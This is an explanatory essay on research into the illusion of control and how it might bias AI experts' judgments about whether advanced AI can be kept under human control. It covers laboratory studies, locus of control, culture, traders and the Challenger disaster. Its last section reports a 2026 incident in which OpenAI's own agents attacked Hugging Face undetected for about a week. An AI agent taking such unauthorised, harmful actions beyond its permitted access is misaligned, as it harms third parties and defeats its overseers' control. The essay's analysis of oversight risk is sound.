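If the experimenter has secretly made the game random, the person is wrong but has reasoned correctly. Someone who had started at 20% would have reached only 33% after the same run of wins. On this view, Langer's marks of skill make people overestimate their control because they usually do indicate skill, and a laboratory game of chance with such marks is an unusual setting.

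This explanation works well for games whose rules are unclear, but it is less convincing when people know the odds. Klusowski and colleagues told participants that every box had the same chance of holding a dollar, and a sizeable minority still gave unequal odds. Experience could justify those answers only if these people had reason to distrust the instructions.

The argument is a reason to look at the experience behind an AI expert's judgment rather than the quality of the reasoning. Most engineers have spent their careers with software that they could patch, restore to an earlier version or switch off, so they would reasonably begin with a high estimate of controllability. Experts disagree about whether experience with ordinary software is a good guide to systems that may be more capable than their makers, so two of them could reason equally well and reach very different answers.

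### Errors that cost less

An illusion of control could also be useful. In *On the Cost of Misperception*, Gossner and Steiner (2018) assume that people can't avoid all errors but can lean towards the less harmful ones. In their model, a person doesn't know whether their choices matter a lot or a little, and the true probability that they matter a lot is p. The person stores a number m, later recalls it with a random error as q, and then picks the action that would be best if q were the true probability. A wrong q does no harm unless it changes which action the person picks.

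When choices matter a lot, one option usually stands out, and a moderate error leaves the person's pick unchanged. When choices matter little, the options are nearly level and the same error is more likely to tip the balance. Overrating one's control therefore costs less on average than underrating it. Gossner and Steiner express the expected loss as

loss = ∫ v″(s) (s − p) ds, taken from s = p to s = q,

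where v″(s) reflects how often two options tie for best at probability s and how much is at stake when they do. Under their assumptions v″ falls as s rises. For illustration, let v″(s) = 2 − 2s and let the true probability be 0.5. Recalling it as 0.7 costs 0.0147, while recalling it as 0.3 costs 0.0253, about 1.7 times as much. If the person's memory is always off by 0.2, upwards half the time and downwards the other half, the best number to store is 0.6. An upward bias of 0.1 is then the best the person can do.

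Gossner and Steiner ran no experiments, and their result depends on what kinds of decisions people usually face. The same mathematics favours exaggerating small probabilities in another of their examples and underrating them in yet another. So the model shows how an illusion of control could benefit people, but not that this is why they have one.

The benefit of overestimating control is also an average over a lifetime of ordinary decisions. In a decision about whether to release a dangerous AI system, overestimating control may do much more harm than underestimating it. A habit that serves experts well in everyday life could therefore do harm if they bring it to that decision. That too is an inference, since the model is about a person's control over their own well-being.

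### When people underestimate their control

None of these explanations was designed mainly to account for underestimates. If frequent success inflates people's sense of control, they should overrate their control over a button that usually works. But in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) reported that people who had a great deal of control underestimated it across three studies. Gino and colleagues concluded that people had seemed to overestimate their control in general because earlier research concentrated on situations where they had little or none.

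In the experiment Collins describes, people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. The click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at the two low levels, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%.

These data are a serious concern because Francesca Gino handled all the data files for the paper, and Harvard later found that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. After the allegations, her coauthors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected and held the data for each joint paper. Moore stated there that he never had access to the raw data for any of the three studies. He also reported that a direct replication of the second study, which was preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance), largely matched the original results.

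That is reassuring, but Moore helped develop both the theory and the paper, so a replication by people with no stake in either would be stronger evidence. He has been willing to publish unfavorable results about Gino's work, though. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) retested a different paper of hers, on how people judge the ethics of decisions that turn out badly, and the main analysis did not support the original finding.

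*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites two older studies, by Jenkins and Ward (1965) and Alloy and Abramson (1979), in which people underestimated their control when it was high, so the case for underestimation does not depend on Gino's data.

### Regressive estimates

One simple idea would explain errors in both directions. When people are unsure how much control they have, their estimates may be regressive:

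judged control = w × true control + (1 − w) × middle value

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when people have better information. With a weight of 0.6 and a middle value of 50, the formula gives these judgments on a 100-point scale:

| True control | Judged control | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 too high |
| 10 | 26 | 16 too high |
| 50 | 50 | none |
| 90 | 74 | 16 too low |
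| 100 | 80 | 20 too low |

An experimenter who tested only the first two rows would find an illusion of control, and one who tested only the last two would find the reverse, even though people in both experiments would be using the same rule. Klusowski and colleagues mention such estimates among other researchers' alternative explanations for apparent illusions of control.

Moore and Healy showed why sensible people would give regressive estimates, meaning ones pulled back towards what they expected beforehand. A student might expect to get 5 questions out of 10 right, find the quiz easy, and leave feeling that they got 9. That feeling is unreliable, as there may have been trick questions, so the student discounts it a little. If the student gives the feeling a weight of 0.6 and the original expectation a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5, or 7.4. On average, students who got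 9 will therefore underestimate their scores. After a very hard quiz, the same caution makes students overestimate, because they suspect they did a little better than it felt.

In a Bayesian model of this kind, the weight comes from a comparison of two uncertainties:

w = V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the scores the student thought possible beforehand, and E is the variance of the errors in the student's impression afterwards. If V is 3 and E is 2, the weight is 0.6. If the impression is perfectly accurate, E is zero, the weight is 1 and the estimate equals the true score. Pulling the estimate towards the middle is thus the best use of poor information, although it looks like a bias to a researcher who knows the true score. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that the pattern appears whenever real and estimated performance are imperfectly correlated.

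Moore and Healy found similar reversals outside laboratory research on control. People often underestimate how much time long tasks will take, but overestimate it for short ones. They are often too optimistic about the future, but they overestimate small risks, such as the risk of dying in the coming year. If people simply thought too well of themselves, we would not expect these reversals.

The formula does not fit all the evidence. With a fixed weight, it predicts that people underestimate even complete control, but people whose mouse click always worked judged their control correctly. This is easy to fix, because a button that never fails leaves little uncertainty, so the weight should rise towards 1. The effect of frequent success is harder to explain. When a button does nothing, true control is zero however often the light comes on, so the formula always predicts the same rating. Yet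 people rate their control close to zero when the light is rare and much higher when it is frequent. One possible explanation is that frequent success biases people's initial impression, and uncertainty then pulls that impression towards the middle.

### Which way AI experts would err

If experts give regressive estimates, the direction of their error depends on how controllable AI really is, which is in dispute. With a weight of 0.6 on the true chance that humans keep control of some future system, and the rest on a middle value of 50%, experts would say 77% on average if the true chance were 95%, which is too pessimistic, and 32% if it were 20%, which is too optimistic. This is an inference from quizzes and laboratory tasks, and nobody has measured the weight for AI experts.

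The middle value doesn't have to be 50%. In Moore and Healy's theory, it is whatever people expected before they saw the evidence. An engineer who expected 90%, after years of working with ordinary software, would say 93% in the first case and 48% in the second. Because no one has yet tried to control a system far more capable than humans, the evidence may be so weak that its weight is close to zero. Experts would then mostly repeat their starting expectations.

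Moore and Healy's theory also predicts that people's estimates of others are even more regressive than their estimates of themselves, because they know less about others. Suppose that all AI companies are equally good at control, and that staff at one company start from a guess of 50 and give the true value a weight of 0.6 when judging their own safeguards and 0.3 when judging their rivals'. If true control is 90 everywhere, they will put their own company at 74 and its rivals at 62. If it is 10 everywhere, they will put their own company at 26 and its rivals at 38. Staff who think their own company is safer would fit the first case, though company loyalty would produce the same answer.

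The frequent-success account predicts only overconfidence, for as long as AI systems mostly behave as intended, however controllable they really are. If advanced AI is in fact easy to control, frequent success would raise experts' estimates of control while uncertainty lowered them, and the two errors might roughly cancel. If it is hard to control, and experts start from a middling or high expectation, both would raise their estimates. Experts would then be most likely to overrate human control when overrating it is most dangerous.

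## Do locus of control and culture change how people judge control?

If the evidence about advanced AI is weak, experts will mostly repeat the expectations they started with. Those expectations may depend on their culture and on their locus of control, which is the belief that one's life depends mainly on oneself or on outside forces. Psychologists have found only weak and inconsistent links between locus of control and how people see risks and AI. Cultures differ more in the kind of control people value than in how much control people think they have. No known study has measured whether culture or locus of control affects judgments about controlling advanced AI.

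### Measuring locus of control

Julian Rotter published the best-known questionnaire in 1966. It has 29 items, including six fillers that disguise its purpose. Each item offers two statements, and the respondent picks the one that seems truer. In one item, the choice is between saying that many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck and saying that people's misfortunes result from their own mistakes. Anyone who picks bad luck gets a point. Totals run from 0, the most internal score, to 23, the most external.

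A single total score on Rotter's scale can obscure differences between a person's beliefs about control. *Why Do We Take Risks?* describes an analysis that found five separate factors in the scale, including belief in luck and low expectations of influencing politics and world affairs. Someone who thinks that hard work leads to success but voting is pointless would get a middling total that reflects neither belief. For AI, the political items may be the most relevant, since keeping control of AI depends partly on governments and other institutions.

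In the 1970s, Hanna Levenson replaced the single total with three scales. Her questionnaire has 24 statements, which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement, as *The influence of coping, perceptions of limitations, interference, and locus of control*, a study of college athletes, describes. *Psychological characteristics associated with COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and resistance* used a shorter questionnaire with the same three parts and three questions for each:

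| Scale | What a high scorer believes | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | My own actions decide what happens to me | "My life is determined by my own actions" |
| Powerful others | People with power over me decide it | "Getting what I want requires pleasing those people above me" |
| Chance | Luck or fate decides it | "To a great extent, my life is controlled by accidental happenings" |

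With separate scales, a person can agree both that effort matters and that luck does, and many people seem to. If internal and external beliefs were opposite ends of one line, their scores would correlate at close to −1, apart from noise in the answers. *Perception of Risk, Self-Efficacy and Social Trust during the Diffusion of Covid-19* reported a correlation of −0.31 in an Italian survey. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reported only −0.03 among young adults in four Arab countries.

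An internal score on a locus-of-control questionnaire doesn't show that someone overestimates their control, because the questionnaire, unlike the button experiments, has no true value to compare the answers with. A self-employed plumber in a busy town and a conscript in wartime could both be right even if they gave opposite answers to every question.

It is also unclear what these scores should predict about people's views on AI. An engineer who thinks powerful people run the world may expect powerful companies and governments to keep AI under control. An engineer with a strongly internal score, who believes they control their own life, may see advanced AI as the first thing that could take that control away. Each could just as easily reach the opposite conclusion.

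### Risk, trust and attitudes to AI

In *Predictors Associated with Health-Related Heat Risk Perception of Urban Citizens in Germany*, people with a more internal locus of control, who feel in charge of their own lives, saw heat as less of a risk, while those with a more external one saw it as a greater risk. The first correlation was very weak and the second was weak. In the Italian survey on Covid-19, people with more internal scores instead saw slightly more risk. The correlation was 0.12, which means that locus of control accounts for about 1.5% of the differences between people. External scores had almost no relationship with perceived risk (0.04). *Attachment, Personality and Locus of Control*, another study of Covid-19, asked specifically about control over health. People with external beliefs saw more risk, but the effects ranged from trivial to small.

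The results may conflict because people who think they can avoid an infection could either worry less about it or take more interest in it and learn how dangerous it is. Evidence on behaviour is also mixed. According to *Why Do We Take Risks?*, people with an internal locus of control took more risks in entrepreneurship and the military but fewer in forestry and construction. Feeling in control may lead a founder to think a gamble will pay off but lead a forestry worker to think that care prevents accidents, and AI developers might respond in either way.

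*How Does COVID-19 Risk Perception Affect Sense of Control?* found a somewhat stronger relationship. Among 262 people, those who saw more risk from Covid-19 felt less in control, with a correlation of −0.21. This study measured people's current sense of control, a kind of perceived control, rather than locus of control. The researchers suspected that perceiving more risk made people feel less in control, rather than the reverse, and designed an experiment to test this. Similarly, if a survey found that worried AI experts felt less in control than confident ones, their worry might be the cause.

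*The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) studied whether people take advice from AI. Its 171 volunteers saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth would be higher or lower than the fourth. Some received suggestions supposedly from an AI algorithm or from earlier players, but a computer had generated them all at random. People with a more internal locus of control followed slightly fewer suggestions from either source. The correlation was −0.17, with a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Sharan and Romano treat it as a real effect. Even if it is real, it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed suggestions.

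Kerbage and colleagues cite Sharan and Romano's experiment as evidence that people with an internal locus of control trust AI more, but Sharan and Romano reported the opposite. Either way, someone who ignores an AI's advice in a card game keeps control of a decision, but may have no opinion about whether people could control a highly capable AI system.

Kerbage and colleagues came closer to the subject by asking 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine how afraid they were of autonomous robots and AI, including robots that make their own decisions and act on them. Fear correlated at 0.04 with internal locus of control and 0.11 with external. After the researchers adjusted for country, gender, where people lived and the other locus-of-control score, neither locus-of-control score had a significant direct relationship with fear.

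Poor measurement may have hidden a stronger relationship. The questionnaire had only two questions for each kind of locus of control, and people's answers to the two external questions did not match well. Its reliability was 0.45 on a scale where 1 would mean no random error, and the reliability of the fear questions was 0.77. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been with perfect measures:

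corrected correlation = 0.11 / √(0.45 × 0.77) ≈ 0.19

Even this figure would account for less than 4% of the differences in fear. The two forms of discomfort with uncertainty had larger correlations with fear, 0.20 and 0.24, without any correction. Fear also differs from a probability estimate, since a person may be frightened by an unlikely event or calm about a likely one.

Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well‑Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, surveyed people in Britain and Arab countries. Each group had 281 people, and the Arab participants all lived in Gulf nations, according to Dolan (2026) in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*. In both groups, people with an internal locus of control thought AI contributed more to their well-being. The questions did not specify a type of AI, so many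 participants may have been thinking of chatbots or recommendation systems. Someone can enjoy these products and still believe that more capable systems would escape human control.

None of these researchers studied AI experts or asked anyone to judge whether advanced AI can be controlled. Their results give little reason to expect an expert's locus of control to explain much of that judgment. A questionnaire about control over AI specifically might explain more, but it would measure something closer to the judgment itself.

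### Changing the world or adjusting to it

Most of the early experiments on the illusion of control took place in the United States, where many people highly value personal influence. In *Standing Out and Standing In* (1984), John Weisz, Fred Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn argued that psychologists had concentrated too much on primary control, which means changing the world to suit oneself. Secondary control means adjusting oneself to the world. An employee who dislikes an early shift uses primary control by persuading the manager to change it, and secondary control by learning to enjoy quiet mornings.

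"Standing Out and Standing In: The Psychology of Control in America and Japan" argued that Americans value primary control more and Japanese people value secondary control more, using examples from child-rearing, religion, work and psychotherapy. The paper interpreted existing research and did not experimentally measure how much the two countries differ. The Japanese psychologist Hiroshi Azuma replied that "secondary control" lumped together quite different ways of yielding.

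The distinction still matters for AI, where directing, correcting and shutting down a system are all forms of primary control. An expert who cares more about secondary control might be optimistic because societies can adapt to AI systems that nobody fully directs. If researchers asked only whether things will turn out well, they could not tell this expert from one who thinks AI is highly controllable.

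Li-Jun Ji, Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett tested cultural differences more directly in *Culture, Control, and Perception of Relationships in the Environment* (2000). They showed American and East Asian (mostly Chinese) participants pairs of simple pictures on a screen and asked how strongly the pictures in each pair went together. The actual correlation ranged from zero to about 0.6. The Chinese participants reported stronger associations, their ratings varied more with the actual correlation, and they were more confident in their judgments. These differences disappeared when participants believed they had some control over the task.

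In another task, participants judged whether a rod was vertical while a tilted frame around it made the judgment harder. The Americans made fewer mistakes than the East Asian participants, and only the Americans became more accurate and more confident when they could turn the rod by hand. Because their accuracy rose along with their confidence, at least some of the extra confidence was justified. The result suggests that having control affects Americans' confidence more, but it doesn't show that they are more prone to an illusion of control.

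In *The Cultural Psychology of Control* (2005), Susumu Yamaguchi and colleagues studied overestimation of control by comparing how optimistic Americans and Japanese people were when they seemed to control an outcome themselves and when a group seemed to control it. The Americans were more prone to an illusion of personal control, and the Japanese to an illusion of collective control, which people exercise together.

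Controlling advanced AI is mostly a job for groups, so this finding suggests that experts from a culture that puts more faith in groups could be more overconfident about it than American experts, even if Americans put more faith in individual control. However, an experimental group is tiny compared with humanity, and nobody knows whether the same optimism extends to an industry of competing companies.

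An external locus of control may also mean different things in different cultures. *Cultural Meaning of Perceived Control*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Cecilia Cheng and colleagues, combined studies of more than 30,000 adults from 18 cultural regions. People with an external locus of control tended to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but the link with anxiety was weaker in collectivist societies, which emphasise the group over the individual. One interpretation is that believing outside forces control your life is less distressing where people see depending on others as normal. The meta-analysis doesn't rank cultures by how much control people believe they have.

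Beliefs about control can also change a great deal within one country. *It's Beyond My Control* (2004), by Jean Twenge, Liqing Zhang and Charles Im, combined locus of control scores from 97 samples of American college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children. Between 1960 and 2002, scores became more external by about 0.8 standard deviations. The average student in 2002 was more external than 80% of students in the early 1960s. A difference between countries that held in 1984 may not apply to people who entered AI research in the 2020s.

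### Wanting control over AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this line of research to AI. They began with a pilot survey of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants chose their ideal from seven pictures of a person and the environment, with arrows showing which had more influence over the other. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, the average choice was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

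The main survey had 348 participants. Each read about one imaginary future AI system, which might manage a home, help people learn or protect endangered species, and then rated how important it was for people to have control over what the AI does. They also rated the importance of feeling a connection with it. Both scales ran from 1 to 5:

| Group | Participants | Importance of control | Importance of connection |
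|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 127 | 4.21 | 2.61 |
| African American | 105 | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| Chinese | 116 | 3.72 | 3.81 |

The Chinese participants thought control less important than either American group, but they still rated it well above the middle of the scale. The groups differed much more on connection. In a set of choices between two kinds of AI, 76% of the Chinese participants wanted the AI to have autonomy, compared with 28% of the European Americans, and about half preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of the European Americans.

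The Chinese participants were also younger on average than the European Americans, and more of them were men (70% compared with 46%). The differences in the groups' answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they acknowledge that other differences between the samples could explain them. They devised the questions themselves and called for more work on whether the questions are reliable and measure what they should.

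These answers measure how much people want control, and they are weak evidence of how much control people expect to have. Two people who think control over AI is vital could both give it the highest rating, even if one expects engineers to maintain it easily and the other expects them to lose it within ten years. Someone who gives control a low rating might trust AI systems to behave well without supervision, or might see nothing to fear in a home-management system.

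People who badly want control may still persuade themselves that they have it, which would fit the self-esteem explanation of the illusion of control. But wanting control could also make people look harder for signs of losing it. Ge and colleagues did not ask how likely people thought humans were to keep control, so their survey can't separate these possibilities.

More recent research has mostly continued to study preferences. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about the ethical principles they prefer in AI systems. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes research by Folk, Wu and Heine in which East Asian participants expected to enjoy conversations with chatbots more than Westerners did. The research used hypothetical scenarios, and people may react differently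 to a real chatbot.

Some of the new evidence doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil saw AI as more humanlike than participants in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. Japan was in the same group as the United States, although Weisz and colleagues had contrasted the two countries. People wanted humanlike AI more in countries that were culturally further from the United States, yet Japanese participants trusted the AI less when its design was more humanlike.

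The largest of these surveys covered over 35,000 people in 35 nations. Dolan (2026), in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, reports that people's feelings of competence and autonomy influenced whether they would let an AI system act as their doctor, teacher or companion, and that the pattern varied by region. These findings are more closely related to control than those of the other surveys, because people who accept an AI doctor give up some control. But they may accept because they assume they can overrule the AI or go back to a human doctor, and the survey doesn't show whether they think they could take control back.

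### Do AI researchers differ by region?

AI researchers from different parts of the world give different forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compared some answers by the region where people had taken their first degree. The median probability given for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe.

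On its own, this could seem to support a cultural explanation, with Western researchers placing more faith in human control. But the answers about AI's overall long-run effects point the other way. Researchers divided 100% among five outcomes, assuming that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans. These are the median answers:

| Region of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
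|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Other regions | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Here the researchers who had studied in Asia were more optimistic about good outcomes and gave the same median probability to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. A theory about culture and control would have to explain why Asian-educated researchers look more worried on one question and more hopeful on another.

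The gap between 5% and 10% may also be smaller than it looks. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can make a median jump. Suppose everyone in two groups answers either 5% or 10%. If 51% of the first group and 49% of the second say 5%, the medians are 5% and 10%, even though the two groups gave almost the same answers.

Different expectations about the pace of AI progress may also explain the regional differences. Researchers educated in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Someone who expects such machines sooner may think there is less time to learn how to control them, but also that their benefits will arrive sooner. That could make a researcher more worried about extinction and more hopeful about good outcomes, even if their beliefs about human influence were no different. Grace and colleagues did not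 test this explanation.

They did ask some researchers about the chance that humans' inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, but did not break down the answers by region. This question comes closer to asking whether AI can be controlled. Even a regional breakdown would be hard to interpret, though, since a low estimate could mean that AI is easy to control or that losing control would not be a disaster.

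### Why culture is hard to use as an explanation

Country averages are weak evidence about individuals. In Ge and colleagues' survey, cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in how important people thought it was to control AI. Based on the averages and the spread of the answers, a randomly chosen European American would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Chinese participant roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Even if experts differed by culture as much as these participants did, where an expert grew up would be a poor guide to that expert's beliefs.

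AI researchers from different countries may differ less in locus of control than the general populations of those countries do. They are a highly selected group who read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often work abroad. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing may have spent 15 years at a company in California. Grace and colleagues would count this person under Asia, while a comparison by current workplace would count them under North America. People who emigrate may also have differed from their compatriots before they left. Nobody has measured the variation between countries among researchers, but it could be smaller still if researchers everywhere tend to have an internal locus of control, perhaps because academic success rewards it.

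Questionnaires may also work differently in different countries. Unless a questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, a difference in scores may not be a difference in beliefs. Kerbage and colleagues give the example of divine predestination in Islam, which leaves room for human effort within God's will. A devout Muslim could therefore agree that fate shapes life without feeling helpless, while a secular respondent who gave the same answer might mean that effort is useless.

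People from different cultures may also use rating scales differently. If the Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' survey preferred moderate answers, this could explain part of their lower rating for control. It could not explain their answers about connection, because their average of 3.81 was further from the midpoint than the European Americans' 2.61. A new survey of AI researchers would need to test whether its questions measure the same thing in the same way across groups (measurement invariance) before comparing the groups' average scores.

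Researchers in different countries may also judge control differently because their circumstances really do differ. A researcher whose government can order companies to stop training an AI system has a reason to be more confident about control than one whose government can't, and both could be right about their own circumstances. Researchers in some countries may also be less willing to criticise AI companies or officials, in which case their answers would reflect caution as well as belief.

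An apparent cultural difference between countries could come entirely from where researchers work. Suppose that in each of two countries, researchers at AI companies put the chance of keeping control of advanced AI at 90% on average and academics put it at 70%. If 60% of researchers work for companies in the first country and 20% in the second, and the rest are academics, the national averages will be 82% and 74%. The eight-point gap would disappear if company researchers and academics were compared separately.

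## Do professionals overestimate control in their own work?

If staff at AI companies are more confident about control than academics are, their jobs may have taught them something true about AI or given them an illusion of control. Research on other professions suggests that either can happen. Some bankers believed they controlled a chart that they could not affect, and NASA's managers greatly underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. Weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty very well, because they soon find out when they are wrong. Developers of advanced AI get much poorer feedback. They had serious failures of control in 2026, but they had recorded too few forecasts for anyone to tell whether they had been overconfident.

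### Traders and a chart they could not move

In the most direct test, *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) measured the illusion of control in 107 people at four organisations that trade in financial markets. According to *The Illusion of Control* (2014), a post on the blog of the investment firm Alpha Architect, the organisations were London investment banks and the participants were 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers.

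Daily Speculations, a website about markets, quotes a Bloomberg column that describes one of the tests. A line on a computer screen started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders that pressing Z, X or C might affect the line, although the keys did nothing. Afterwards they asked the traders how much influence their typing had had. Some realised that it had had none, while others were convinced that they had been in full control.

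Traders with the strongest illusions of control tended to get lower ratings from their managers and lower total pay. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues concluded that the illusion is harmful, at least in this job. That is plausible, since a trader who feels in control may hold on to a losing position, believing it can still be rescued. But the correlation doesn't establish that the illusion caused the poor results. Traders who were doing badly may have had more need to feel in control, or weaker analytical skills may have led to both the illusion and the poor results.

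The study compared traders with one another, so it doesn't show whether they are more or less prone to the illusion than other people. It does show that some traders still overestimated their control despite working in a bank. It also gives some reason to take laboratory tasks seriously. Presson had found that students who overrated one kind of control did not necessarily overrate another, but in this study traders' scores on an artificial task were related to their success at work.

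Traders see their profits and losses every day, but luck has a large effect on those results, which makes it hard to learn from them how much control they have. If a trader with no skill makes money in half of all months, the chance of at least nine profitable months in a year is about 7%. Among 107 such traders, about eight would have a year that good, and each could easily attribute it to skill.

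### Managers who expect to improve the odds

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how executives think about risk with decision theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. They found that managers were quite insensitive to estimates of probability and paid particular attention to whether they would meet critical performance targets. The managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

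That distinction depends on control, because a roulette player has to accept the odds, whereas a manager who launches a risky product expects to improve them, perhaps by cutting the price or replacing a supplier. The manager may well be right. March and Shapira had no true odds to compare these beliefs with, so their work is evidence that managers treat risk as something they can control, but not that they overestimate their control.

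A manager at an AI company who hears that there is a 5% chance of losing control of a system may likewise treat this as a problem for the staff to solve. Whether that is sensible depends on how much time people would have to act after something went wrong. If managers in AI pay as little attention to probabilities as the executives March and Shapira studied, the percentages they give in a survey may be poor evidence of the beliefs that guide their decisions.

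### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

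He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure for the whole Shuttle had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been around one in a million. NASA made changes after each accident, so no single figure fits the whole period, but changes meant to make the Shuttle safer can't explain why losses were so much more frequent than management expected.

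Much of this confidence seems to have come from earlier success. On several flights before the accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Because the Shuttles came back safely, officials considered the erosion acceptable. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

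Twenty-four successful flights were also far too few to support management's figure. If each flight had a 12% chance of failure, the Shuttle would have had about a 5% chance of completing 24 in a row.

Officials also loosened their definition of failure. Cracks had appeared in the turbine blades of the main engines, and America's aviation regulator would have counted any crack as a failure. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed under a looser rule that counted only a completely broken blade.

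All this looks like the effect of frequent success on people's sense of control, but organisational pressure could have produced the same figures. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If they were exaggerating, they may not have had an illusion of control at all, since they need not have believed what they said.

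The estimate from Rocketdyne also points to pressure or loyalty. Its engineers presumably knew the engines as well as anyone, but they worked for the company that sold them, and they put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. A similar gap between staff at an AI company and outside experts would be just as hard to interpret. These were also estimates of how reliable a machine was, not of anyone's influence over it.

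Hindsight may have widened the gap between the engineers' estimates and management's. Feynman talked to the engineers after the accident, when everyone knew that a Shuttle could fail, and some of them might have given lower estimates of the risk a year earlier. But management was already confident before the accident, when a NASA document from February 1985 described the probability of success for a crewed mission as "necessarily very close to 1.0".

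### What good calibration requires

Experts can do much better than this. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. Their job is almost ideal for learning this skill, because they make a similar judgment every day and find out the next day whether it rained.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two main conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough for experts to learn its patterns, and experts need long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

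Judging control requires something more. Forecasters don't influence the rain, but an engineer who wants to know how much a safeguard does must also see how the system behaves without it. This is how far the conditions hold for AI:

| Condition | Rain forecasts | Common failures of current AI | Loss of control of highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future resembles the past | Mostly | Partly, since new models arrive every few months | Unknown |
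| Experts make many similar judgments | Yes, daily | Yes | No |
| They soon learn the outcome | Yes | Often | Perhaps never |
| The outcome is clear | Yes | Usually | Experts disagree about the definition |
| They can see what happens without their action | Not needed | Yes, in tests without safeguards | Probably too dangerous to test |

Forecasts of common failures can be quite good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, describes how the company estimated the behaviour of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release. OpenAI had Sol write a new final reply in past conversations with an older model, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, it simulated the older model and compared the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so if the true rate were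 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 8 or 12.

Even so, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for the older model, because it had since changed its forecasting method. Developers can learn little from feedback if they change the measure before the results are available.

Nobody has yet tried to control AI far more capable than people, so none of this experience helps much in judging whether they could. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them. An AI developer who makes the worst kind of mistake may not get to learn from it and try again, as a weather forecaster can the day after missing a storm.

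### Failures of control in 2026

Even with current systems, feedback can be slow. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July, but the company didn't know that its own agents were responsible until about a week later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the following day.

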